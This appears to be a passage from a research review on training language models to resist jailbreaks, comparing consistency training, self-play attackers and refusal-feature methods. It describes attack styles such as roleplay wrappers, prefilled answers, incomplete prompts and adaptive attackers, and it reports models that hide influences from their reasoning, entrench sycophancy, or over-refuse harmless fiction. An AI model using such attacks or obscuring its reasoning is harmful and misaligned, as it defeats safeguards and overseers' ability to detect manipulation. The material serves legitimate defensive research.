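Activation consistency trains the model to produce those states without the edit. Its loss is

activation loss = average over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(x̃) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x̃) is the hidden state of the model being trained as it processes the wrapped prompt, and h₀(x) is the original model's hidden state as it processes the plain request. The double bars give the distance between the two hidden states, so the loss doesn't involve a response. The target h₀(x) stays fixed, so training can reduce the loss only by changing how the model represents the wrapped prompt.

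The two prompts have different lengths, so the researchers had to decide which tokens to compare. They used only the longest ending the two prompts share, because training on all positions made the model's behaviour unstable. If a wrapper adds text after the request, the shared ending may be only the markers that close the prompt. Those markers could still be a useful place to intervene, because Chowdhury and colleagues found that roleplay weakens the harmfulness signal most at the tokens just before the answer.

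This table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm is a set of requests chosen to be unambiguously harmful, to which the researchers added jailbreak wrappers. WildGuardTest contains jailbreak attempts that people labelled as harmful.

| Training target | ClearHarm attack success | WildGuardTest attack success | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
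| No further training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Responses from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Preference pairs | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Output consistency | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation consistency | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Output consistency protected the model much better than activation consistency, but the model answered fewer harmless prompts. Averaged over the two tests of each kind, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time with output consistency and 38.1% with activation consistency, compared with 57.5% for the original model. The share of harmless prompts answered was 75.5% with output consistency, 88.3% with activation consistency and 93.8% for the original model. Combining both losses did about as well as output consistency alone, with 6.6% attack success and 75.7% of harmless prompts answered.

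Part of the loss of helpfulness on harmless requests comes from how the researchers ran the comparison. They trained without the harmless prompts that developers normally mix in to limit over-refusal. They also chose each method's settings by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some of the rejected settings lost less helpfulness but gained less safety. The harmless test sets were small, with 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, so the XSTest column can't be used to rank the trained versions.

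The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, following written instructions, and it recorded only whether the model had refused or complied. Irpan and colleagues checked its verdicts on deliberately difficult cases and agreed with 91% of them for harmful requests and 79% for harmless ones. The results combine jailbreaks that had appeared in training with new ones, so they don't show how well either method handles an unfamiliar style.

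Activation consistency looks better on some other models. On Gemma 2 27B, it cut the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5%, and the model answered slightly more harmless prompts than before. On Gemma 3 27B, the rate fell only from 76.4% to 56.3%. Output consistency lowered the rate to 3.5% on Gemma 2 and 11.0% on Gemma 3. The researchers don't explain why activation consistency worked so much better on the older model.

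Gemini tended to decline directly after output consistency training, whereas after activation consistency training it more often explained its refusal or stayed in character while withholding the harmful information. Some users might prefer these latter responses.

Activation methods have a clear limit when an attacker supplies the opening of the answer. A language model processes each token using only the text before it, so the hidden states for the earlier prompt are identical with or without that opening, and the activation loss has nothing to correct. When Gautam and colleagues tried an activation method against this attack, the opening still raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance by 50 points, compared with 52 before training. On Gemma 3 27B, the increase grew from 36 points to 80.

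### The problem of outdated responses

Developers often reuse safety data from earlier models. Irpan and colleagues point out that the old responses may follow rules the developer has since changed, or may come from a weaker model and make the new one less capable. Consistency training avoids both problems by generating new responses from the current model each time. The researchers tested only the effect on ability. The benefit for changed rules follows from the design, provided that the current model already obeys the new rules on plain requests.

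In the sycophancy experiments, training Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 90.3% to 66.4%. Training it on its own responses left the score at 89.1%.

The jailbreak experiments used responses from only one model generation earlier, and the results were mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more harmless prompts after training on Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses than after training on its own, but it was also easier to jailbreak. Both Gemma 3 models were harder to jailbreak after training on older responses, but they answered fewer harmless prompts. For example, older responses reduced jailbreak success on ClearHarm to 6.1% for the 27B model, compared with 11.0% for output consistency, but the model answered only 69.9% of the jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts, compared with 89.4%. These differences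 may reflect how cautious each older model was more than how capable it was.

All three models in the jailbreak comparison scored lower on MMLU after training on the older responses, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The evidence therefore supports avoiding responses from a much weaker model, but gives less reason to discard data from the previous model generation if the developer's rules haven't changed.

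### Scoring the model's own attempts

Output consistency generates its target responses once, before training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (May 2026) instead has the model write new answers throughout training. The model in training is the student, and a frozen copy of the original model is the teacher. Each step works like this:

1. The student reads the wrapped prompt x̃ and writes an answer.
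2. The teacher reads the plain request x, followed by the student's answer, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
3. Training makes a token less likely if the student gave it a higher probability than the teacher did, and more likely if the student gave it a lower one.

For the token y_t at position t, the difference is

δ_t = log p_student(y_t | x̃, earlier tokens) − log p_teacher(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

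Suppose the student begins a scene containing the forged note with a word that has a probability of 0.6 under the student but 0.01 under the teacher, which is given only the plain request. Then δ is log(0.6 ÷ 0.01), or about 4.1, and training pushes the word's probability down sharply. If the student instead begins a refusal with a word that has a probability of 0.3 under the student and 0.9 under the teacher, δ is about −1.1, and training pushes the word's probability up. The average of δ over the student's own answers measures the divergence between the two models' predictions.

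The teacher never writes a response, so there is no fixed text for the student to memorise. The student also gets feedback on its own mistakes, including ones that no prepared dataset contains. But the feedback is probably clearest at the start of an answer. Once the student has written a compliant opening, that opening is in the teacher's context too, and Qi and colleagues showed that safety-trained models often continue a harmful answer after it has begun.

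The researchers trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests, each wrapped in a roleplay or other invented scenario. They compared this training with output consistency training on the same data. Both methods brought attack success close to zero on a fixed set of jailbreaks for 100 new requests.

They then used reinforcement learning on 15 harmful requests to train a new attacker, the language model Qwen2.5 7B, against each defended model. The attacker wrote a jailbreak, received the target's answer with its StrongREJECT score, and could revise the jailbreak up to four times. The best score determined its reward. In the final test, the attacker had eight sessions of five attempts for each of 83 other requests, and any success in those 40 attempts counted against the defence.

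The next table gives attack success in both tests, followed by scores for science questions (GPQA Diamond), mathematics (MATH-500) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

| Model and training | Fixed jailbreaks | Trained attacker | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, original | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Output consistency | 0.0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
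| On-policy consistency | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Output consistency | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| On-policy consistency | 0.0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, original | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| Output consistency | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| On-policy consistency | 1.1% | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

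The paper gives conflicting results for output consistency against the trained attacker. The abstract reports that it stopped 87% of attacks on average, but the introduction states that the attacker broke 87% of the requests. In the detailed results, the attacker succeeded on 16.9%, 12.0% and 0% of requests, so the defence held on about 90% on average. The discussion of the results gives even lower attack success rates for the two Qwen models, 12% and 4%. The introduction is therefore wrong, and it greatly overstates the advantage of on-policy training against this attacker.

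After output consistency training, the attacker never succeeded against gpt-oss-20b, but the model could answer only 6.8% of the mathematics questions. The judge counts an attack as successful only if the answer is specific and convincing, so attacks may have failed because the model was too badly damaged to write one. The researchers also note that it refused far more harmless requests.

On-policy training preserved general ability better overall, but calling the degradation "minimal" understates it. Qwen3 8B lost 19 points on science and nearly 22 on mathematics, and Qwen3 4B lost 16 on following instructions. The comparison also varied more than the training target. The researchers trained the output-consistency models at ten times the learning rate and for five to nine passes over the data, whereas Irpan and colleagues used one pass. These settings may have caused some of the damage to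 those models.

Training an attacker against each defended model is a much harder test than a fixed list of jailbreaks, but this attacker's examples were all roleplay and scenario jailbreaks, the same style as the defenders' training data. The results don't show whether an attacker that started from ciphers or long priming prompts would also fail. On-policy training was also slower. The three runs took about 16 hours in total, compared with roughly 20 minutes for output consistency, though partly on different hardware.

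The procedure also works when the teacher has more information than the student. In another experiment, the researchers gave the teacher a relevant safety fact, such as the age below which children shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes, and trained the student to raise such concerns without seeing the fact. Like deliberative alignment, this aims to make the model recall guidance that isn't in the prompt. On topics absent from training, the procedure did better than supervised fine-tuning on two of three models and equally well on the third.

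### A comparison that finds little benefit

In June 2026, Gautam and colleagues reported much weaker results for output consistency. They trained five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, using the same filter as Irpan and colleagues. The average attack success rate on ClearHarm was 35% before training and 36% after. It stayed at 23% on JailbreakBench and rose from 23% to 25% on new WildJailbreak requests.

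They also introduced two other internal targets. Matching attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, reduced average jailbreak success to 27% on ClearHarm and 16% on JailbreakBench. The other target, activity inside the layers that process each token after attention has gathered information from earlier ones, had almost no effect on jailbreaks.

Although the average improved, attention matching made Qwen3 4B, which had been resistant, considerably easier to attack. Its ClearHarm rate rose from 6% to 27%. The two Gemma models improved substantially, having started at around 50%. After training, all five models had rates between 23% and 31%, regardless of where they had started.

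The amount of training data may explain part of the difference from the 2025 results. The filter left only 65 to 175 requests per model, and the researchers updated only a small set of added weights. The small number of requests can't be the whole explanation, because output consistency nearly eliminated fixed jailbreaks in the on-policy study with 100 requests. But that study trained more aggressively and damaged the models more. The strength of the protection seems to depend on more than the target, so a fair comparison of targets would have to match the training effort and the loss of ability.

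Two inconsistencies in the paper limit what else the comparison can show. In one table, the jailbreak results for the original activation method are identical to those for output consistency, but according to another table's caption, the researchers didn't test the original method on jailbreaks. They also trained a model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. Its ClearHarm figure rose from 49% to 87%, which they label as attack success in one table and as the refusal rate in another. They describe the change as a harmful side effect in the main text and as a benefit in the appendix, so it isn't good evidence for either.

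In a separate analysis of sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B, the three internal methods changed the model's hidden states in similar directions, while output consistency changed them in a largely unrelated direction. Irpan and colleagues had already seen a sign of this in the same model. During output consistency training, its hidden states for plain and wrapped prompts moved further apart, even as its answers became more consistent. A model can therefore learn to give both prompts the same answer without learning to represent them the same way.

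### When the model's own answer is a bad target

Consistency training is useful only if the behaviour it copies is good. A model that would write the forged note on a plain request could learn to write it just as reliably inside a play. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this concern in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* by giving models a known fault and then applying consistency training. They used seven forms of the training and four kinds of fault, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

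The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the models showed each fault after output or activation consistency training. A negative number is an improvement.

| Fault given to the model | Output consistency | Activation consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad bad behaviour after training on narrow harmful data | −17.5 | −17.2 |
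| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to suppress faults that vary from one prompt to the next and strengthen those that appear reliably. The sycophantic models nearly always agreed and gave praise in the same way, while the models that exploited scoring flaws did so in many different ways. Sycophancy showed a statistically clear increase with activation consistency but not with output consistency, where 35% of the runs improved.

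This is consistent with the better sycophancy results from 2025. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose answers were usually sound when the prompt contained no misleading opinion. Africa and Mani had deliberately made their models sycophantic, so the target answers were often sycophantic too.

For jailbreaks, the filter that keeps only refused plain requests deals with the most obvious form of this problem. The filter depends on the judge that decides what counts as a refusal, and it can't detect a harmful request that is missing from the dataset. The on-policy method similarly depends on the teacher. If the teacher would comply with a plain request, it will assign high probabilities to a compliant answer, and the student will learn to comply too.

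Africa and Mani also found that average harmful compliance on StrongREJECT rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. This is a reason to test for harmful answers again after any such training. But the result doesn't measure how well consistency training works against jailbreaks, because most of the runs used other methods, such as having a model revise or score its own answers, and none trained on refusals of wrapped harmful requests.

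Copying the whole answer can cause another problem in models that reason before they respond. The reasoning about a plain request doesn't mention a wrapper, because there isn't one. Training a model to reproduce that reasoning after a wrapped request therefore also trains it not to mention the wrapper, even if the wrapper still affects its answer. Developers who read the model's reasoning to look for manipulation would then find less evidence of it.

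Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found this effect in sycophancy tests on Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. After output consistency training, the models were much less likely to mention a misleading hint when it had changed their answer. Control models trained in the same way, but on prompts without hints, showed no such drop.

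Their alternative, rate matching, trains only how often a behaviour occurs and leaves the wording free. The model answers each version of a question many times. Let p be the share of answers that follow the hint when it is present, and q the share that choose the same option when it is absent. Each answer to the version with the hint then gets the reward

reward = −(p − q) × (T − p)

where T is 1 if that answer follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 40% and q is 5%, an answer that follows the hint gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Reinforcement learning lowers p until the two rates match, and at that point the reward is zero for every answer.

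Rate matching reduced the influence of kinds of hint that were not in the training data as much as output consistency did in Llama, and more in gpt-oss-20b. The models mostly continued to mention the hints, although gpt-oss-20b did so less often for the kind it had trained on. Rate matching used 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for output consistency, but the model had to answer each version of each question 128 times. For jailbreaks, T could record whether the model complied with the harmful request. Imran and colleagues list this as future work, so it isn't yet known whether rate matching would keep a model's reasoning about a roleplay or fictional wrapper visible while making it refuse.

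## Does the protection extend to new styles and to attackers who adapt?

Adversarial tuning often protects a model against new attack methods that produce prompts like those in its training data. There is much less evidence that it works against unfamiliar forms of text. An attacker who can test prompts on the defended model also usually does better than one who uses a fixed list of jailbreaks.

### Four levels of test

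Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to write a forged doctor's note when the request is part of a play. Four tests, in rough order of difficulty, show how far the protection extends.

| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New request in a known wrapper | The harmful request | A forged payslip in the same play |
| New wording of a known style | The text of the wrapper | The note in another scene, with different characters and rules |
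| Held-out style | The kind of wrapper | The note as a question about the past, or in code |
| Adaptive attack | Anything the attacker likes | Revised versions, each based on how the defended model answered the last |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the next. If it has learned to recognise the text of one play, it will refuse to write the payslip in that play but may write the note in another. In the WildTeaming experiments, training on an older collection of jailbreaks more than halved the success rate of prompts from the same source but barely changed the success rate of prompts from other sources. A model that recognises roleplay in general may still answer a harmful request phrased as a question about history. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained against optimised strings, was the weakest of ten models against past-tense requests.

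A model that resists every jailbreak style on a test list may still be vulnerable to a style that isn't on it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests in each of nine styles and to 80% in a tenth. A test that omits the tenth style would show an attack success rate of 1%, and an average over all ten would show 8.9%, but an attacker who finds the tenth style would succeed on 80% of requests.

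The order isn't strict. A held-out style may have hardly worked even before training, and an adaptive attacker may use only one style. The attacker in the on-policy consistency experiments, for example, learned from each defended model's answers but started only from roleplay and invented scenarios.

### Training on incomplete prompts

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, found little transfer of protection even between close variants of one jailbreak. In this jailbreak, a form of priming, the user leaves a harmful question unfinished and adds a few words that lead into an answer. Models tend to complete the sentence before they refuse, so a refusal can come after the harmful content. The researchers sorted the added words, or cues, into nine types, including those that introduce a method, an example, a numbered procedure or a source.

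In a test of open models on 210 harmful questions, the attack success rate was 26.4% for complete questions and 38.4% for incomplete ones. These rates count any answer the judge gave a harmfulness score above zero. With a stricter threshold of 0.5, the rates were 13.8% and 25.0%, so the gap doesn't depend on the lenient scoring.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 incomplete harmful prompts from another dataset, each followed by an immediate refusal. Some prompts stopped mid-sentence, some led into an example and some led into a method. Training on only these three types of cue left seven others for testing transfer.

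The results were poor even for the endings used in training. Attacks that led into a method became much less successful, while the others stayed close to their original rates. Of the seven new types, resistance clearly improved only against the one that starts a numbered procedure. According to the paper's main text, the model became more vulnerable to most of the others, giving more harmful answers and refusing later, but the graph's caption describes marginal changes with several cases of deterioration. The paper shows these changes only in graphs, so the lack of transfer is clearer than the size of any harm. The training helped more with complete questions than with the incomplete ones it was meant for.

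Kim and colleagues attribute this to shortcut learning. A distinctive phrase that introduces a method is easy to associate with refusal, while a phrase that introduces an example is a weaker signal because it is common in harmless text. If they are right, the model learned which words precede a refusal but not that it should stop an answer that is turning harmful. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the behavior of the WildTeaming models that learned to refuse anything shaped like a jailbreak. Including harmless incomplete prompts in the training set might have discouraged the shortcut, but the paper doesn't describe any.

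After the same training, Qwen3 4B refused sooner but gave harmful answers more often, and the quality of its text declined. Kim and colleagues suggest that this model normally handles such requests by reinterpreting them safely, so an abrupt written refusal conflicted with its usual behaviour. If so, the model's own safe answers might have been a better training target.

The attack may also matter less in ordinary chat products than the averages suggest. On Llama 3.1 8B, leaving questions incomplete raised the success rate from 32.9% to 57.9% without the markers that normally separate the user's words from the assistant's, but only from 16.7% to 18.2% with them. On Qwen3 4B, however, the markers made the attack more successful.

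### Training against an attacker that improves

A fixed set of prompts encourages shortcuts because the model sees the same patterns repeatedly. Some researchers therefore train an attacker alongside the defender. Once the defender refuses the current jailbreaks, the attacker has to find others, which become new training examples. This resembles the two-level objective described earlier, with the attacker doing the inner search.

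In January 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, had a single model play both parts. It receives a harmful goal, writes a jailbreak for it and then answers that jailbreak. A judge scores the answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), and the score determines both rewards:

defence reward = (5 − score) ÷ 4

attack reward = (score − 1) ÷ 4

An answer that scores 2 gives the defender a reward of 0.75 and the attacker 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

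The system also keeps a pool of past failures and returns to them during training. It chooses which to replay by

priority = (1 − latest reward) + c × √[ln N ÷ (n + 1)]

Here n is the number of times the system has replayed the case, N is the size of the pool, and c is a constant. The first term favours difficult cases, and the second favours cases the system has rarely replayed. A case leaves the pool once the model handles it well enough.

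Wang and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 harmful goals and filtered the test set to include only new goals. The table gives the range of attack success across the four models for five of the six attacks.

| Attack | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public roleplay prompts | 82.1–94.8% | 1.3–2.8% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 32.4–41.2% | 2.1–3.7% |
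| Repeated rewriting by a model (PAIR) | 68.2–85.3% | 2.2–6.7% |
| Repeated rewriting by a model (TAP) | 64.5–79.5% | 1.3–7.4% |
| Optimised strings (GCG) | 78.4–91.2% | 1.5–8.8% |

These are large reductions for attack methods that the researchers didn't use in training. Most of the benefit remains after removing either replay or the use of a single model for both roles. On Qwen2.5 7B, success rates for the six attacks were 1.3–3.0% with the full system, 4.3–5.8% without replay and 4.9–7.1% with separate models for the two roles.

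It is less clear how unfamiliar the test prompts were. The model wrote its own training jailbreaks, and some may well have used roleplay or fiction, but the paper doesn't compare them with the test prompts. It also doesn't test encoded or past-tense requests. The rewards cover only harmful goals, so a model that refused everything would earn the maximum defence reward. In a separate test, the trained models refused about a quarter of the safe prompts, fewer than models with the other defences did, but the paper gives no figure for the original models.

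*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker and a defender against each other and includes harmless requests in the game. The attacker rewrites some of these to look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses to answer. An attacker trained against a fixed defender converged on a few patterns, while one trained together with the defender produced prompts that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning. For models that already had safety training, the largest reduction in attack success across 14 benchmarks was 95%.

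Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove that a defender in this kind of game would be safe against every prompt if both sides reached equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy. The defender can always refuse, which the proof assumes earns zero, while a harmful answer earns it less than zero. If any prompt still produced a harmful answer, the attacker could gain by switching to that prompt, so the players would not be at equilibrium. But "safe" here means safe according to the reward model, and they acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach. In practice, the training attacker tries only a small part of what people could write.

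Companies now use the approach on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, mainly to resist prompt injection, with attacks from a model that had learned by playing against many defenders. The paper cites models' tendency to overfit to limited sets of attacks as a reason for the work, and still describes robustness as "far from solved".

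### How new were the attacks in the CHASE tests?

The clearest comparison of training prompts comes from Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker to rewrite harmful requests and gave it no examples of jailbreaks. Its reward was

reward = StrongREJECT score × match between the answer and the original request

Both parts run from 0 to 1. Multiplying them keeps the attacker from scoring well by changing the subject. A detailed answer that scores 0.9 but has a match of only 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.09, whereas averaging would give 0.5.

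The defender, Llama 3.1 8B, was first trained with a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. This method teaches little when every answer gets the same score, and at first the model complied with all of the attacker's successful rewrites. After this stage, it refused 48% of them. The researchers then sampled many more answers and fine-tuned the model on the best refusals, together with refusals of plain harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

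They tested the defender on 200 harmful requests with five attack families: PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, which appeared in earlier experiments, plus persuasion techniques (PAP) and translation into little-used languages. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with prompts from PAIR in place of the attacker's rewrites. The table gives mean StrongREJECT scores, averaged over the two sets of requests. Lower scores are better.

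| Attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR prompts | CHASE, one round | CHASE, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.138 | 0.508 | 0.248 |
| TAP | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.270 | 0.086 |
| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.457 | 0.216 | 0.060 |
| Persuasion | 0.559 | 0.535 | 0.270 | 0.093 |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0.088 |
| Mean | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 | 0.115 |

After one round of CHASE training, the mean score was 43.2% lower than for the original model. Training on PAIR prompts lowered it by 28.6%, but more than three-quarters of that reduction came from PAIR attacks. When PAIR attacks are excluded from the mean, the reductions are about 51% for CHASE and 9% for the PAIR-trained model. The PAIR-trained model did very well against PAIR but gained little against TAP, even though TAP also uses a model to rewrite requests repeatedly. This is good evidence that the choice of training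 prompts affects how well protection transfers to other attacks.

The five attack families generate prompts by different methods from the one used in training, but the prompts themselves differ less. Markasserithodi and colleagues report that their attacker came to use fiction, personas, hypothetical scenarios and academic settings. They think the protection transferred because these framings recur in PAP, TAP and AutoDAN. For those three attacks, the experiment is therefore closer to a test of new wording than of a held-out style.

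Translation is the one family with a clearly different form, and its average score rose slightly. The increase came from the JailbreakBench requests, where the model refused 77% of translated requests, down from 92%. The scores are still low, so the answers probably gave little practical help. But there is no sign that learning to refuse fictional framings helped the model refuse requests in unfamiliar languages.

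Even though roleplay was a familiar framing, hand-written roleplay prompts still succeeded on 27.8% of requests to the defended model. The paper gives no figure for the original model. The defended model had also become overcautious about harmless fiction. It answered only 8% of safe XSTest questions set in contexts such as games and stories, compared with 68% of those about historical events. The researchers acknowledge that it responds more to a request's framing than to its intent.

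Some of the test requests may also not have been new. One appendix describes 1,000 training requests from BeaverTails, a large public dataset, while another describes 1,000 from both BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. The evaluation used 100 JailbreakBench requests, and that benchmark contains only 100 harmful ones. If the second description is right, some test requests also appeared in training.

### Removing the refusal signal during training

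Another way to avoid dependence on particular prompts is to leave jailbreaks out of the training data and simulate their effect inside the model. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. Their method, ReFAT, uses the difference between the model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, which they call the refusal feature. In three models, four different attacks all shifted the hidden states in roughly the opposite direction to this feature. Restoring the feature to its usual value for harmful requests stopped nearly all of the attacks.

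ReFAT removes this signal while the model reads a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse anyway. If r is the direction of the refusal feature, scaled to length 1, each hidden state h becomes

h′ = h − (h · r) r

The product h · r measures how much of the signal is present, and subtracting that amount removes it. The model then has to recognise the harm from other information. The researchers removed the signal from a random half of the harmful examples, so that the model also practised refusing with the signal intact. They recalculated r every four training steps because the hidden states change as the model learns. In normal use, the model runs without this edit.

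The training data consisted of 5,000 plain harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 safe prompts from XSTest. The table gives average attack success for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Ordinary refusal training used the same data without removing the signal.

| Attack | Original models | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50.7% | 46.8% | 13.8% |
| PAIR | 46.0% | 34.0% | 14.0% |
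| AutoDAN | 30.8% | 21.1% | 12.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 35.4% | 10.8% | 7.3% |
| Direct removal of the refusal signal | 77.2% | 55.0% | 16.8% |

No attack prompts appeared in training, so the first four rows measure transfer. Of these attacks, removing the signal during training helped most against optimised strings and automated rewriting. Against human-written jailbreaks, which are the most like roleplay, ordinary refusal training achieved most of the reduction, and on Gemma the two methods had the same rate, 9.9%. The rate fell most for the attack that removes the signal directly, which is the most like the training.

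ReFAT also takes much less compute than searching for attacks. It uses about 50% more forward passes (runs of the model on an input) than ordinary fine-tuning, while R2D2 uses thousands of forward passes for each training step.

The method had trouble with unfamiliar language. Yu and colleagues found that some successful attacks pushed the model to answer in another language or in very colloquial English. The harmless requests used to calculate the refusal feature were ordinary English instructions, and the researchers suggest using more varied ones. The translation results in CHASE suggest a similar weakness, although CHASE works very differently. Yu and colleagues didn't test encoding or long priming prompts.

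*AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides further evidence that a defence can transfer without jailbreak examples. The method learns which attention heads to adjust and by how much. When trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when the training also included human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings. The method differs from adversarial tuning, but the result suggests that the models already had information about the harm in the wrapped requests.

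### Does preference optimisation protect better than fine-tuning?

If fine-tuning on refusals encourages shortcuts, preference optimisation might do better, because it also trains the model against harmful answers. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, found a large difference between existing models trained in these two ways. They attacked each model with GCG, so the results concern optimised strings rather than reframed requests.

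Several fine-tuned models refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-optimised ones. But after 100 steps of the search, attack success had risen by at least 40 percentage points on most of the fine-tuned models and not at all on two preference-optimised models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B. Strings found on other models also worked more often against the fine-tuned models than against the preference-optimised ones.

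Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model to imitate responses from Llama 2 7B Chat. It learned to refuse plain harmful requests but did not gain the chat model's resistance to GCG, so imitating a robust model's responses evidently doesn't reproduce everything that model's training achieved.

This doesn't show that preference optimisation made the difference, because the Llama 2 chat models had also gone through extensive human safety testing and the two groups of models had different training data. In the only controlled comparison, the researchers trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one with each method. GCG broke both about equally quickly and often. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for preference optimisation to work well.

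Irpan and colleagues' experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash are more relevant to reframed requests. With the same sort of pairs, both methods lowered average attack success to just under 6%. Preference optimisation showed no clear advantage in either comparison that used matching data.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) developed attacks against each of 12 well-known published defences and broke all of them fully or substantially.

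The CHASE results show how much a fixed test can miss. Stored PAIR prompts failed on every JailbreakBench request to the defended model. But when PAIR was run against the model directly and could revise each prompt after a refusal, the model refused only 11% of the time, the same rate as before the training. The average StrongREJECT score did fall, from 0.705 to 0.565, because the answers were less specific and convincing. These results use different judges and measures, but that can't explain a contrast this large.

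Markasserithodi and colleagues also retrained their own attacker against the defended model after each round. This table shows the attacker's results, averaged over the two sets of requests. Unlike the StrongREJECT score, the success rate doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

| Target of the attacker's training | Attack success rate | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51% | 0.47 |
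| Model after one round of defence | 62% | 0.24 |
| Model after two rounds | 76% | 0.22 |

The attacker became better at avoiding refusals, but the answers it obtained were much less useful. The second round of defence lowered the mean score for the five outside attack families from 0.272 to 0.162, but hardly changed the score against this attacker, which was still learning.

Some of the lower scores may reflect a less capable model. After the first round, the defender scored 5.50 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.42 for the original model. A model that writes worse answers overall will also give less specific and convincing answers to harmful requests, even when it doesn't refuse them.

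## How many harmless requests does the training cause a model to refuse?

The number of harmless requests a model refuses depends largely on whether its training data includes harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. Including them kept refusals of such prompts close to zero in the WildTeaming experiments, but this can work much less well. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 3 8B on the jailbreaks it was worst at refusing, and its refusals of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. When the training data also included an equal number of harmless prompts of this kind, the model still refused 49.0%.

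### Learning to refuse the wrapper

If every request for a play in a training set also involves a forged document, a model can reach a low loss by learning to refuse plays instead of forgery. The error appears only later, when the model refuses to help a drama student with a harmless scene.

A model may also react to a wrapper it has never seen paired with a refusal. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained detectors that read a model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. Some of the models do not use attention, the mechanism found in most language models, or combine it with another mechanism. The training prompts were harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded harmful, all without wrappers. The researchers then put harmless requests into jailbreak templates, counted how many the detectors flagged, and retrained the detectors with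 wrapped prompts, both harmful and harmless.

| Model and place where the detector reads | Wrapped harmless prompts flagged | After training on wrapped prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 78% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2 7B, attention output | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2 7B, Mamba output | 100% | 100% |
| RWKV-6 | 0% | 0% |

The original detectors were trained without wrappers, so they can't have learned to associate them with harm. The wrappers themselves must have shifted the models' internal activity in the direction that the detectors classify as harmful. Retraining the detectors fixed this in most cases without making them worse at detecting wrapped harmful requests. It failed at one place in Zamba2, where a simple detector apparently can't separate the effect of the wrapper from that of a harmful request.

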